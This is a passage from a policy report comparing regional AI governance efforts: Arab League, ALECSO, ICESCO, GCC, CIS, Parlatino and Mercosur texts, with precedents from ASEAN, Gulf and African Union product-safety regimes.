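Work on the League's own charter had started earlier, with a Palestinian proposal. Palestine's communications ministry worked on it with the Arab Information and Communication Technologies Organization (AICTO), a League body. In April 2024 a League committee chaired by the Secretary-General called on AICTO to draft a charter, and the League's Economic and Social Council approved this in September. The working group discussed a final draft on 2 June 2025, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2025).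 The finished charter, the Arab League's *الميثاق العربي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2025) ("Arab Charter for the Ethics of AI"), is dated July 2025 and lists the working group as its author.

Later reports disagree about which charter the League approved and when. In late August 2025 Lokmat Times' *Arab League urges stronger Arab cooperation in AI, increased investment* (2025) said that the League had endorsed its charter the month before. Middle East AI News covered the same event but reported that the League had approved the ALECSO charter. In February 2026 the League's Secretary-General, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, said that the communications ministers had approved the Arab Charter and its action plan in January, according to Egyptian Gazette's *AL chief* (2026).

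These dates are consistent if the July endorsement came from the working group and the ministers approved the charter six months later. The ministers met in Cairo on 22 January 2026, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy's *The Arab Ministerial Council for Communications and Information Systems adopts* (2026). That report concerns a different project and does not mention the charter, but 22 January is the most likely date for the approval.

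| Text | Who adopted it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Arab AI strategy | Arab communications ministers | January 2025 | Cooperation between governments |
| Riyadh Charter | Members of ICESCO | March 2025 | AI in the Islamic world |
| ALECSO charter | ALECSO | June 2025 | Education, culture and science |
| Arab Charter | Arab communications ministers | January 2026 | AI in general |

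### What the Arab Charter asks for

The Arab Charter describes itself as guidance that does not replace national policy or law. It contains 40 principles under six headings: identity, ethical innovation, responsible use, governance, Arab cooperation and sustainability. It says its emphasis on Arab culture, language and values distinguishes it from other international texts. For instance, it warns that systems built elsewhere could push Arabic aside or spread content that conflicts with Arab and Islamic values.

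The charter's list of risks also includes deepfakes, cyberattacks and extremists who use AI to develop weapons. Its introduction mentions the fear that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape control. But none of the 40 principles calls for developers to test their models for these dangers.

Under the main safety principle, developers should meet safety standards at every stage and disclose security breaches to the competent authorities. Under other principles, they should disclose risks such as bias in advance, give people a way to challenge automated decisions, and keep a human in charge of decisions with serious effects. The principles apply to general-purpose systems as well as those built for one task, so they cover frontier models.

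The charter's advice on implementation is more specific. Developers should assess the ethical impact of a system before they release it. Regulators should set up independent reviews of AI systems and write rules with penalties. Governments should adopt "binding standards" for assessing the ethical impact of technical projects before launch. A country that followed all this advice would have a deployment requirement, though not necessarily an evaluation requirement.

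The charter does not define an ethical impact assessment or specify who should see the results. A company could examine whether its chatbot insults religious beliefs, publish a favourable report and never check whether the chatbot helps people write malicious software. Both checks could be worthwhile, but they need different experts and tests.

The charter's strictest provision, in an appendix, covers machines and devices that steer or control themselves. A human operator must keep the final decision and be able to stop or override the machine safely, and a neutral auditor must check it before it may operate. For a self-driving car or a drone, this would amount to approval before use, which the EU does not require for frontier models. The provision refers to machines and devices, so it is doubtful that it covers an AI agent that exists only as software. The charter doesn't name an auditor.

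Another clause may weaken all of these provisions. The charter says it should not be read as restricting research, innovation or the use of new technologies, including those that sometimes outperform humans. A developer could cite this clause against a regulator that wanted to delay a release.

Monitoring is still mostly a proposal. The Arab League suggests a permanent body to coordinate members, periodic reports on their progress, and regular revisions of the text, perhaps by the working group. It asks its specialised organisations to track members' voluntary compliance. The charter sets no deadline for any of these tasks. The action plan the ministers approved may fill some of the gaps, but Aboul Gheit gave no details of it in his February speech.

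Members without rules of their own may gain the most from the charter. Its appendix lists national ethics texts from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Kuwait and Libya, and one that Syria is preparing. A ministry in Mauritania or Yemen could use the Arab Charter as a starting point for its own rules. However, ten of the League's members also belong to the African Union, so their governments now have two non-binding frameworks to reconcile.

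### ALECSO's charter for schools, culture and research

The ALECSO (2025) charter covers fewer subjects but gives more practical advice. Each of its 16 principles comes with guidance for education, culture and scientific research. Eighteen experts from 16 Arab states took part in the consultations.

Under the safety principle, the people who build and use AI systems should prevent unintended harm, measure a system's reliability, document its development and install automatic alerts for faults. In education, however, the guidance is mainly about keeping content accurate and consistent with the approved curriculum. In research, models should be tested for accuracy and measures should be taken against harmful use.

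The provisions on transparency and accountability would help people contest decisions. For example, a university that used AI to rank applicants would have to disclose the system's error rate, explain a rejection to the applicant and review the decision on request. It could not leave the choice to the software alone. The charter also calls for protecting whistleblowers, which could matter for safety because a company's employees may be the only people who know about a worrying test result.

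ALECSO recommends open-source AI as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. A university that runs an open model on its own computers can study it closely and keep using it if the developer leaves the market. The charter does not discuss the drawback that nobody can recall the copies if the model proves dangerous.

ALECSO relies on member states to set up monitoring mechanisms and on researchers to develop indicators, but neither group has done so yet. It encourages governments to change their laws and penalise violations, and offers technical help. Members' education ministries could apply much of the charter without new laws by writing its principles into their contracts for school software.

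### The Riyadh Charter

ICESCO, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, has members outside the Arab world, including Indonesia and Senegal. In September 2024, it launched the Riyadh Charter on AI with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, at a summit in Riyadh. It presented the charter to education ministers in Muscat the following month, according to ICESCO's *ميثاق الذكاء الاصطناعي للعالم الإسلامي* (2024) ("AI charter for the Islamic world"). Fifty-three member states approved it unanimously in Tunisia in early 2025, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025).

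Supporters of the Riyadh Charter think existing international texts do not fully reflect Islamic values. ICESCO and SDAIA (2026), in *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*, report that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of Islamic law scholars, discussed the charter as a moral guide for AI. The Arab Charter cites the Riyadh Charter as a source and says it aims to protect basic rights and encourage international cooperation in line with Islamic and human values.

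Fifty-three states approved the Riyadh Charter, giving it a wider reach than anything the League could adopt. But ICESCO, like the League, has no authority over AI companies. The charter does show that Saudi Arabia can find a large audience for its AI policy without going through the League.

### The Gulf Cooperation Council

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) consists of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It has a non-binding guiding manual on the ethics of using AI, and there is no clear public sign that it has adopted a binding AI rule. Its charter requires decisions on substantive matters to be unanimous among the states that vote, so Saudi Arabia or the UAE could block a binding rule.

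The GCC would still be a more practical place than the League to start with common tests. Only six members would have to agree, instead of 22, and all six have comparatively high incomes and already share a customs union and product standards. Their combined population is only about 60 million, but their governments and state-owned companies are large customers for AI, which gives them more market leverage than their population alone would.

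### Egypt's proposed council and the "Arab alliance"

Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, proposed an Arab council of ministers for AI and emerging technologies at a forum in New Alamein in August 2025. The council would coordinate national policies and strengthen the Arab position in global AI development. Arab communications ministers already supervise the AI working group, but they also handle telephone networks, postal services and the rest of the digital economy. Middle East AI News called the idea timely because most members now had senior officials in charge of AI.

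There is no clear public sign that the League has created the council. When Aboul Gheit listed the League's work on AI in February 2026, he did not mention the council but included an Arab AI Initiative that leaders had adopted at a development summit in Baghdad. The initiative is meant to help members exchange expertise and take part in global talks.

A new ministerial council would give the League a clearer place to decide on AI rules. Member states would still have to carry out those rules with their own staff, and Somalia has far fewer specialists than the UAE.

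A different proposal, for an "Arab Alliance for Artificial Intelligence", addresses this problem more directly. It came out of a two-day dialogue on AI at the League's headquarters in February 2025, whose participants issued the Arab Academy for Science, Technology and Maritime Transport's *Final Statement of the Arab Dialogue Circle on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AICTO and the Arab Federation for Digital Economy supported the proposal at the working group's meeting that June. The Federation's assistant secretary-general, Ayman Ghoneim, argued that no strategy would have much effect without stable institutions behind it, and he wanted the alliance to have something like a permanent secretariat.

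The Arab Federation for Digital Economy suggested that contributors could receive shares, make free loans or donate assets such as AI models. This might pay for commercial projects, but it is a poor way to fund safety testing. Testing earns little money and sometimes delays a product, so an organisation that had to repay its backers would have a reason to do less of it.

### The League's own staff and money

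The League has no agency comparable to the EU's AI Office. When its AI working group met in June 2025, an adviser to Egypt's communications minister chaired the meeting, an Arab academy hosted it, and the League's secretariat sent a delegation led by the director of its communications department. The group draws on officials who have other jobs in their own ministries. This arrangement is reasonable for writing a charter but not for examining frontier models.

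The League is also short of money. In the late 2010s its budget was roughly $60 million a year, less than a tenth of the African Union's present budget, and members often paid late. Members would have to contribute extra money for a serious testing programme, and only a few could afford much.

### What Saudi Arabia and the UAE have

Those few are mainly in the Gulf. In 2025 Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by its $1 trillion Public Investment Fund. Cheap energy and plenty of land help the country attract data centres. The UAE appointed the world's first minister of state for AI in 2017. It has agreements with American companies, including OpenAI, for a large computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. In 2025 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon Arabic, a language model for standard Arabic and regional dialects.

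Other members rely more on foreign partners. Egypt and Italy agreed to open a joint AI centre, and Morocco signed an agreement on training and research with the French developer Mistral. Pericàs Riera warns that parts of the region could come to depend on a few outside suppliers because they lack skills, research capacity and regulation.

Computing power is useful for safety testing, and so are model builders, since people who can train a language model usually know how to test one. An evaluation centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could check whether a foreign model's safeguards still work when a user writes in Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic. Few testers outside the region are likely to prioritise this, and almost every League member would benefit.

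The same governments use AI in ways a regional safety body might need to question. Dubai's police use real-time facial recognition in a system called Oyoon. In Riyadh's parks, more than 1,600 cameras feed a system that looks for unusual behaviour and alerts supervisors to unauthorised gatherings. The EU bans most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. Pericàs Riera cites critics who suspect some governments of "ethics-washing", or endorsing ethical principles abroad while keeping broad exceptions for security at home. If the League borrowed its testers from such governments, it could struggle to examine surveillance systems independently.

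### The Arab Monetary Fund's study of preparedness

*National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026) attempts to measure these differences by comparing eleven countries' plans with their capacity to carry them out. It covers Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Arab Monetary Fund, a regional financial institution in Abu Dhabi, published the paper in June 2026, but the conclusions are Bendob's own and do not necessarily represent the Fund's position.

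Bendob first used software to search national AI strategies for terms related to the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 countries on digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. He then used cluster analysis to group countries with similar profiles, and compared what each strategy emphasised with the country's score on the index.

The analysis divided the countries into three groups. "High-Tech Hubs" have advanced infrastructure but weak ethical governance. "Nascent Innovators" have skilled people and growing research and business networks. "Digital Catch-Up" countries still need to invest in the basics. Strategies across the region cover ethics at length, but countries are much less able to act on it. The region's average preparedness score is below the world average.

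Bendob also found that less prepared countries had more ambitious strategies, which he attributes partly to complacency among the leaders. Another possible explanation is that a government that has already built its data centres has less reason to promise them in a strategy, so a count of terms could make it appear less ambitious. The method measures what governments emphasise in writing, which is only a rough guide to what they intend to do.

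The index is a limited guide to safety because it measures how ready a country is to use AI across its economy. Good internet access and a skilled workforce raise the score even if no public body can test a model. The governance result is more relevant because it suggests that the best-equipped countries have not built equally strong oversight. The study omits half of the League's members, including Sudan, Yemen and Somalia, which probably have the least capacity to apply a charter.

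Bendob recommends that governments turn their ethical commitments into binding laws and give institutions the capacity to apply them. He also proposes a regional AI observatory to track progress, encourage cooperation and improve accountability. The observatory could supply the periodic reports that the Arab Charter calls for, and it would cost far less than a testing laboratory. It would depend on governments supplying figures that might embarrass them, as would the review of members' progress that the Lowy Institute proposed for ASEAN.

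### Do the strong Gulf states need the League?

The League depends more on Saudi Arabia and the UAE than the reverse. The two countries can negotiate directly with the largest AI companies, which want their capital, energy and data centres, and could make safety tests a condition of any deal. An agreement through the League would bring in more customers, but they would have to share influence with 20 other governments, many of which have less to offer a developer. Saudi Arabia's partnership with ICESCO and the UAE's national AI charter suggest that both are comfortable working outside the League.

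They also have an interest as developers, because a strict Arab testing rule would apply to Humain's products and to Falcon as well as to American and Chinese models. Pericàs Riera recommends that the EU invite large Arab AI companies to sign its Code of Practice. She counted 28 signatories, none of them from the region. A Gulf developer that followed the EU's rules would have less use for separate League rules, especially if it hoped to sell in Europe.

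The Gulf states still have reasons to share their testing capacity. If other Arab countries trusted Gulf tests, Saudi and Emirati developers could sell there without repeating them, and Arabic would carry more weight in decisions about how companies evaluate their models. Poorer members could accept the results through mutual recognition and avoid the cost of their own laboratories, but they would want to know that the testers were independent of the state-owned companies whose models they examined.

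The League could arrange this without much money by agreeing on a common set of tests in Arabic and rules for publishing the results. It would have to choose which dangers to prioritise. In his February speech, Aboul Gheit focused on jobs, since most people in the Arab world are under 30, and on the risk that the race to build advanced models would crowd out concern for society. Those priorities are reasonable for the region, but they would not by themselves lead anyone to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

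## Regional bodies in the Americas and Eurasia

Arab justice ministers already write model laws on other subjects, and the African Union proposes them for AI in its strategy. Two regional assemblies elsewhere have each written a model law on AI. The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, adopted one in April 2025. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, or Parlatino, produced its own in 2024. A model law is a finished text that each national parliament can enact, change or ignore, so it is soft law until a parliament passes it.

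Most other AI texts in these regions are declarations. In 2022 leaders at the Summit of the Americas in Los Angeles promised responsible use of AI, "consistent with domestic legislation", according to a later Organization of American States text on AI reproduced by Digital Watch. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists AI declarations that Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted in Santiago in 2023 and in Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024. The list has no separate entry for the Caribbean Community, but it isn't exhaustive. At a further meeting in Santo Domingo, Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed on priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026). The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed cooperation on AI at its 2025 summit in Tianjin.

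### How the CIS Assembly makes a model law

The CIS Interparliamentary Assembly brings together delegations from national parliaments and meets in St Petersburg. Its *Положение о разработке модельных законодательных актов и рекомендаций* (2026) ("Regulation on drafting model legislative acts and recommendations") sets out the current drafting procedure.

A national parliament, a CIS body or one of the Assembly's own committees proposes a subject and explains why members' laws on it should be more alike. The Assembly's secretariat then chooses a drafter. After a committee approves the draft in principle, the national parliaments have 30 days to comment. The drafter revises the text, and the committee then either sends it to the full Assembly, returns it for more work or drops it.

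A model law may include alternative versions of the same article for each parliament to choose from. For example, one version could require a state laboratory to test an AI system, and another could let a country without a laboratory accept a foreign test.

After the Assembly adopts a model law, parliaments must regularly tell the secretariat how they have used it, or why they consider it inadvisable to use it. The Assembly's committees discuss the answers. The regulation sets no deadline for enacting model laws and no penalty for failing to enact them.

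### What the CIS model law on AI contains

A committee of the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly (IPA CIS) adopted the concept for a model AI law in October 2023, according to IPA CIS's *Concept of Model Law on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023), and the full Assembly adopted the law eighteen months later. UIIP NAS of Belarus, an institute of the Belarusian academy of sciences, reports in *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025) that it wrote the law.

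In *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (2025), the Russian legal scholars Tereschenko and Tokolov analysed the draft shortly before the Assembly adopted it, and the Assembly may have changed some details after their analysis. The draft sorts AI systems into four risk groups, much as the EU does. It bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk or a clear security threat. High-risk systems include those used in critical infrastructure, education, hiring, policing and the courts. The draft sets transparency requirements for medium-risk systems and no special requirements for low-risk ones. It does not cover military AI.

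The draft also calls for regular quality assessments of a system's accuracy, robustness, performance and fitness for purpose during development, production and use. Such an assessment could reveal that a medical chatbot gives wrong doses, but it would not necessarily reveal that a model can help someone attack a power grid. Tereschenko and Tokolov do not mention a separate category for general-purpose models or a computing threshold like the EU's.

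The CIS draft is broader than the EU's AI Act in one respect, because it covers research and development as well as products on the market. Lawyers dispute whether the EU can act when a model escapes from a company's test before release. A country that enacted the CIS draft would have a stronger claim to authority in such a case. Tereschenko and Tokolov consider this scope too wide because, they argue, existing civil law and technical rules are largely sufficient for research. They also found almost no provisions for the individual stages the draft is supposed to cover.

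A more serious criticism is that the draft makes researchers, developers, producers and investors all manage risks at every stage of a system's life, without saying who is responsible for what. An investor who only paid for the research cannot do that, and a developer could argue in court that the duty belonged to somebody else. A parliament would have to rewrite this part before it could fine a company.

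The CIS Assembly's 2023 model law on digital health care is stricter about medical AI than the later general AI law. It allows clinics to use only AI systems that have passed clinical tests and that the state has registered as medical products. This rule would be a deployment requirement in any country that enacted it, and it is much easier to apply than the general AI law because health ministries already register medical products. A public body would also record unwanted responses and dangers to patients.

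### Russia's influence and the missing evidence of use

Russia has the strongest position in the Assembly. Valentina Matvienko, the speaker of its upper house, chaired the Assembly's Council when the AI law passed (IPA CIS, *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session*, 2025). Another Russian senator chaired the committee that approved the draft (IPA CIS, *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use*, 2025).

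IPA CIS's *Work Continues on Draft Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) lists proposals for the draft from Russia's digital ministry and from Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that develops its own AI models. Experts from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan also commented. The Assembly has not explained which comments changed the draft, so it is unclear whether Sberbank obtained weaker rules for its own products.

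An earlier case suggests how a large member can spread its rules this way. The Assembly's 2016 model law on the internet would require service providers to store citizens' personal data inside the country unless national law provides otherwise, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *New model law on Internet regulation*. Russia had introduced a similar requirement the year before.

Influence over a model law does not necessarily extend to national law. Kazakhstan adopted an AI law on 17 November 2025, seven months after the Assembly's vote. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, describe it as the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. Russia's general AI bill appeared only in March 2026, according to the law firm BGP Litigation's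 *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) ("The AI law in Russia").

The dates and the wording are both weak evidence that Kazakhstan followed the model law. Kazakh officials were already drafting AI rules before the Assembly voted. An earlier Kazakh draft code, described by Vishnyakov (2025) in *The Prospects of the EAEU and the CIS*, defined AI as a system of hardware and software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead defines it as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results comparable or superior to those of human intellectual activity. Kazakhstan may have taken the new wording from the model law, but it could also have borrowed it from Russia's national AI strategy of 2019 or Uzbekistan's of 2024, which already had very similar definitions.

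No public evidence clearly shows that any parliament has changed its law because of the CIS text. By April 2025 the Assembly had adopted 714 model laws and other documents, but that figure does not measure how much parliaments have enacted. The reports that parliaments send to the secretariat would be much better evidence if the Assembly published them.

### The Eurasian Economic Union has the power but no AI rules

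The Eurasian Economic Union, unlike the CIS Assembly, could set binding AI safety rules. Its technical regulations set compulsory safety requirements for products and override its members' national rules. A company selling lifts or toys in Kazakhstan has to meet the same requirements as in Russia.

According to Vishnyakov, the Union had not systematically used this power for AI by early 2025. He proposes a common ethics code first, then a digital code that would classify AI systems by risk and create a single Union-wide register. Companies on the register would have equal access to all five markets. The Union is able to offer this access, and it would give developers a commercial reason to accept checks.

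The digital code could be hard to agree on. Russia has debated one of its own since 2017, and Vishnyakov reports that a presidential council of legal experts found no grounds for adopting it. A technical regulation might be quicker, but the Union designed its system of technical regulations for physical products. It would suit a robot or car containing AI better than a model used over the internet.

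Russia has about four fifths of the Eurasian Economic Union's population, so a company would care mainly about access to Russia. The other members could gain from a joint rule because a developer might ignore Armenia or Kyrgyzstan if they acted alone. But they would also be tying their rules to a country whose state-controlled companies build AI. Each government has a veto in the Council of the Union's commission, which lets small members block a Russian proposal but does not help them pass one of their own.

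### Parlatino's model law

Parlatino is based in Panama City and consists of delegations from more than twenty national parliaments. One of its committees decided unanimously in September 2023 to write an AI law. The acknowledgements in Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* (2024) ("Model Law on Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean") list a team of nine, including members of the Cuban and Uruguayan parliaments, university researchers and two staff members from UNESCO's science office in Montevideo. Parlatino employees and student interns helped.

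The law has thirteen articles. The longest lists rights, many of them from a declaration by a Spanish university. Some let people have a human review an automated decision that affects their rights, learn the logic behind it and obtain compensation for harm. Others have little to do with AI, such as the right to disconnect from work or to decide what happens to one's social media accounts after death.

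Under the model law, each country chooses its own authority to apply the rules. The authority can issue general regulations and technical plans, judge violations and impose penalties, but national rules set the size of those penalties. The model law does not require a test before release. A determined authority could perhaps introduce one by regulation, though a company would probably challenge such a costly duty if no article mentioned it.

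The most surprising part is the introductory note, which reproduces the 23 Asilomar principles that AI researchers and other experts agreed on at a conference in California in 2017. One calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Another calls for strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves. Article 2 makes the note an inseparable part of the law, so a parliament that enacted the full text would formally recognise dangers that the African Union's safety section and ASEAN's first guide barely discuss. But none of the thirteen articles requires developers to follow these two principles.

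The region's best-known AI bills originated outside Parlatino. Brazilian senators introduced theirs before Parlatino decided to write anything. GRULAC (2025), the Latin American and Caribbean group in a worldwide association of parliaments, describes Brazil's bill as aligned with the EU's AI Act, and Chile's as drawing on UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the EU model. Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi, in *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* ("The challenge of regulating artificial intelligence"), describe Latin American debates as fragmented because the region has no common strategy.

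### Mercosur's recommendation

The clearest use of Parlatino's text so far is in another non-binding document. Parlasur is the parliament of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that includes Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay, Uruguay and Bolivia. In April 2026 it adopted *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) ("Ethical and responsible use of artificial intelligence"), which takes a list of AI's ethical problems from the Parlatino law.

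Parlasur addressed the recommendation to the Common Market Council, where Mercosur's governments make decisions. Parlasur wants governments and developers to monitor AI systems at every stage and assess their ethical impact, with more scrutiny where the risk is greater. It also wants doctors, not software, to make final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. It justifies public regulation partly on the grounds that developers themselves have admitted self-regulation is not enough.

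The text is unclear about who would supervise AI. One clause provides for an authority to do so "in Mercosur", but the next leaves each state to choose its own. A single authority could have negotiated with developers on behalf of roughly 280 million people, whereas Uruguay's would represent fewer than four million.

The Council can adopt binding decisions, but only by consensus, and members usually have to write them into national law before they take effect. The Council has no duty to follow Parlasur's advice. Brazil has about three quarters of Mercosur's population, yet the recommendation does not cite the Brazilian bill and relies mostly on UNESCO and Parlatino. Brazil could have more influence through its own legislation, because a developer that changed a model for Brazil might offer the same version to its neighbours.

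### Model laws compared with treaties and guides

A model law is more useful than a guide for a country with few legal specialists. ASEAN's guides advise companies to keep a human in charge of serious decisions, but an official who wanted to make this compulsory would have to turn the advice into legal duties. A good model law already contains the definitions, duties and powers. However, companies can follow a guide immediately, whereas a model law is written for parliaments, which may not act on it for years.

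A model law is weaker than a treaty because states may change or ignore it. Suppose the CIS Assembly added an article to a model law requiring an independent laboratory to test powerful AI models before release. Uzbekistan might enact it unchanged, Kazakhstan might let developers test their own models, and Armenia might do nothing. A developer could then release an untested model in Armenia, and Uzbekistan would have little reason to accept Kazakh test results. With a treaty, the three would have to agree on one version and ratify it, and each could complain if another ignored it.

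That agreement might take years and produce a weaker rule. Because no government has to accept a model law, its drafters can be more ambitious, but they can also write duties that nobody could carry out, like those the CIS draft gives to investors. Treaty negotiators are more likely to notice such mistakes, since their own governments will be bound by the text.

Regional organisations could also combine a short treaty, which would oblige members to have an AI testing law and to accept one another's results, with a model law that supplies the detailed wording. For organisations that aren't ready for a treaty, the CIS reporting rule is worth copying, because it requires a parliament that leaves a text unused to explain why.

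## How regional bodies have set safety rules for medicines, devices and data

Few regional organisations outside Europe have binding AI rules, but some have set technical requirements for companies in older fields. ASEAN has common safety rules for cosmetics and medical devices, and the Gulf states have them for toys and electrical appliances. The African Union has created a medicines agency and a treaty on data protection, though both took much longer to come into operation.

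| Rule | Adopted | In force | States bound | What a company must do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN cosmetics directive | September 2003 | September 2003, with national laws due by January 2008 | 10 of 11 | Notify each national regulator and keep a safety file |
| ASEAN medical device directive | November 2014 | January 2015 | 9 of 11 | Get a licence and register the device |
| Gulf regulation on toys | May 2013 | January 2014 | 7, with no ratification step | Analyse the risks and obtain the Gulf mark |
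| African Medicines Agency treaty | February 2019 | November 2021 | 33 of 55 | Apply to national regulators, as before |
| Malabo Convention on data and cyber security | June 2014 | June 2023 | At least 15 of 55 | Declare most uses of personal data to a national authority |

### ASEAN's cosmetics directive

The cosmetics rules began with a July 1997 request from an industry group, the ASEAN Cosmetic Association, which asked officials to remove trade barriers by harmonising members' technical rules (ASEAN, 2021). A manufacturer selling the same face cream across the region had to satisfy a different system in each country, and some countries, such as Malaysia, required approval before sale.

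In 2003, ASEAN's then ten member governments signed an agreement in Phnom Penh to harmonise cosmetics regulation. It took effect on signature, without ratification. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN much later, had not signed by August 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *2003 Agreement on the ASEAN Harmonized Cosmetic Regulatory Scheme*.

Under the agreement (ASEAN, 2003), companies no longer need prior approval to sell a product, but they must notify the regulator in each country where they plan to sell it. They must also keep a file on the product's ingredients, manufacturing method, safety assessment and known side effects, which the regulator can inspect at any time. Regulators do most of their checking after the product is on sale. Even if a product meets every rule, a member country can provisionally ban it on good evidence of a health hazard, or for religious or cultural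 reasons.

The hardest technical question was which cosmetic ingredients to allow. ASEAN largely avoided it by adopting the EU's lists, "including the latest amendments", so scientists who advise the EU do much of the work of assessing ingredients. Luke Nottage, a law professor, writes in the University of Sydney's *Cosmetics regulation under national and ASEAN law* (2015) that these lists banned more than 1,300 substances, compared with 11 under US federal rules.

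Several members had started putting the directive into national law by early 2008. Thailand, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar followed about eighteen months later, and Indonesia in 2013, sixteen years after the industry's request. New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) still calls this relatively fast for ASEAN in its case study *ASEAN cosmetics regulation*.

Enforcement has been weaker than the rules. Audits of companies' safety files in Malaysia found significant non-compliance, according to the University of Sydney article, and the region had no shared system for reporting harm from cosmetics. In CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *Decoding cosmetic regulation differences within the ASEAN region* (2019), Nicole Ling of Procter & Gamble explained that national rules still differed because of delays, translation and overlapping laws.

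### ASEAN's medical device directive

Faulty medical devices can do more harm than cosmetics, and the rules for them are stricter. The ASEAN Medical Device Directive (ASEAN, 2015) sorts devices into four classes by risk. The seller needs a licence and must register the device in each country where it is sold. Unless the device is exempt, the national regulator or a body it recognises assesses whether the device is safe and works as intended. Companies must report serious malfunctions, and regulators must warn one another when they act on them.

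The definition of a device includes software intended for diagnosis or treatment, so a program that uses AI to find tumours in scans must be registered like any other device. A general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside the definition, even if thousands of patients ask it for a diagnosis, because the definition depends on the purpose the product's owner gives it. A frontier developer can stay outside these rules by stating that its model is not for medical use.

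The directive does not provide for mutual recognition. A company that has registered a device in Singapore can reuse the same document format in Thailand, but Thai officials still make their own decision. Each member also keeps the right to choose its own level of protection.

Ratification was slow. The directive took effect on 1 January 2015, but only for states that had ratified or accepted it. ASEAN (2014) lists Singapore as the first, in November 2015, so the directive bound no state for its first ten months. The Philippines became the ninth in March 2021. The record lists no ratification or acceptance by Brunei or Timor-Leste.

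Ratification dates are a poor guide to what governments did at home. Laos accepted the directive in December 2015 but was still adjusting its laws nearly four years later, according to Conventus Law (2019). The same article listed Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia as fully compliant, a year before Malaysia ratified. Malaysia's medical device law dates from 2012, two years before the directive was signed. Sasikala's presentation for the country's regulator, *Introduction to ASEAN Medical Device Directive*, matches the law to the directive almost article by article. ASEAN had set up a working group on devices in 2005, so Malaysian officials probably knew what the regional text would require.

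Laos has since made progress. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reports that the Lao regulator classifies devices by ASEAN's common risk list and assesses for itself any that do not fit. In *Overcoming Implementation Challenges*, Vetrivel, Mahalingam and colleagues (2026) expect full adoption across the region by the end of the decade. They blame the delays on uneven expertise, the cost to small manufacturers and weak monitoring after sale, but give few figures for individual countries.

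### The Gulf conformity mark

The Gulf Standardization Organization (GSO) is the standards body of the Gulf Cooperation Council, and its rules also apply in Yemen. It issues mandatory technical regulations, according to GSO's *Conformity Assessment Scheme*, and products that meet them carry the Gulf mark. The system closely resembles the EU's CE marking.

The regulation on low-voltage electrical equipment divides products into two lists. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that products on List 1 comply. Products on List 2, which had thirteen product groups in 2018, need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent testing organisation that GSO has registered. The maker of a hair dryer, for example, analyses the risks, has a notified body examine the product, and prints a mark with a QR code that an inspector can scan to identify that body.

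International certification companies do much of this work. TÜV Rheinland's *Gulf Technical Regulation on Low Voltage Equipment ("G-mark")* says that the German company was the first international organisation to register for it. Relying on such companies meant that the Gulf states did not have to build all the laboratories themselves. The drawback is that manufacturers pay the companies that judge their products. The EU has the same concern about outside evaluators of AI models.

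The mark became compulsory for low-voltage equipment in all seven countries on 1 July 2016, according to Bureau Veritas' *GCC Conformity Marking* (2019), but the countries implemented the rule at different times. Intertek's *Conformity to G-Mark Regulation Now Enforced for Exports to Saudi Arabia* (2018) reported in February 2018 that Saudi Arabia had only recently begun to enforce it. The UAE cabinet approved the regulation in January 2019 and gave the national standards authority a central role in enforcement, according to Legal Wires' *Cabinet Resolution Regarding Approving the Gulf Technical Regulation*.

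The states had a strong reason to carry on because they share a customs union. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2019 Regarding Approving the Gulf Technical Regulation* (2019) refers to uniform procedures at the ports where goods first enter. A container that clears customs in Dubai can continue to Riyadh, so Saudi Arabia benefits from proper checks in Dubai.

### The African Medicines Agency

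The African Union launched a programme to harmonise medicines regulation in 2009. At the time, companies had to submit the same medicine to one national regulator after another, and neighbouring countries sometimes approved the same generic drug years apart. The programme led to the African Medicines Agency. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026) give an insiders' account of the agency's history in *The African Medicines Agency*. Darko heads the agency and Ismail works for the programme.

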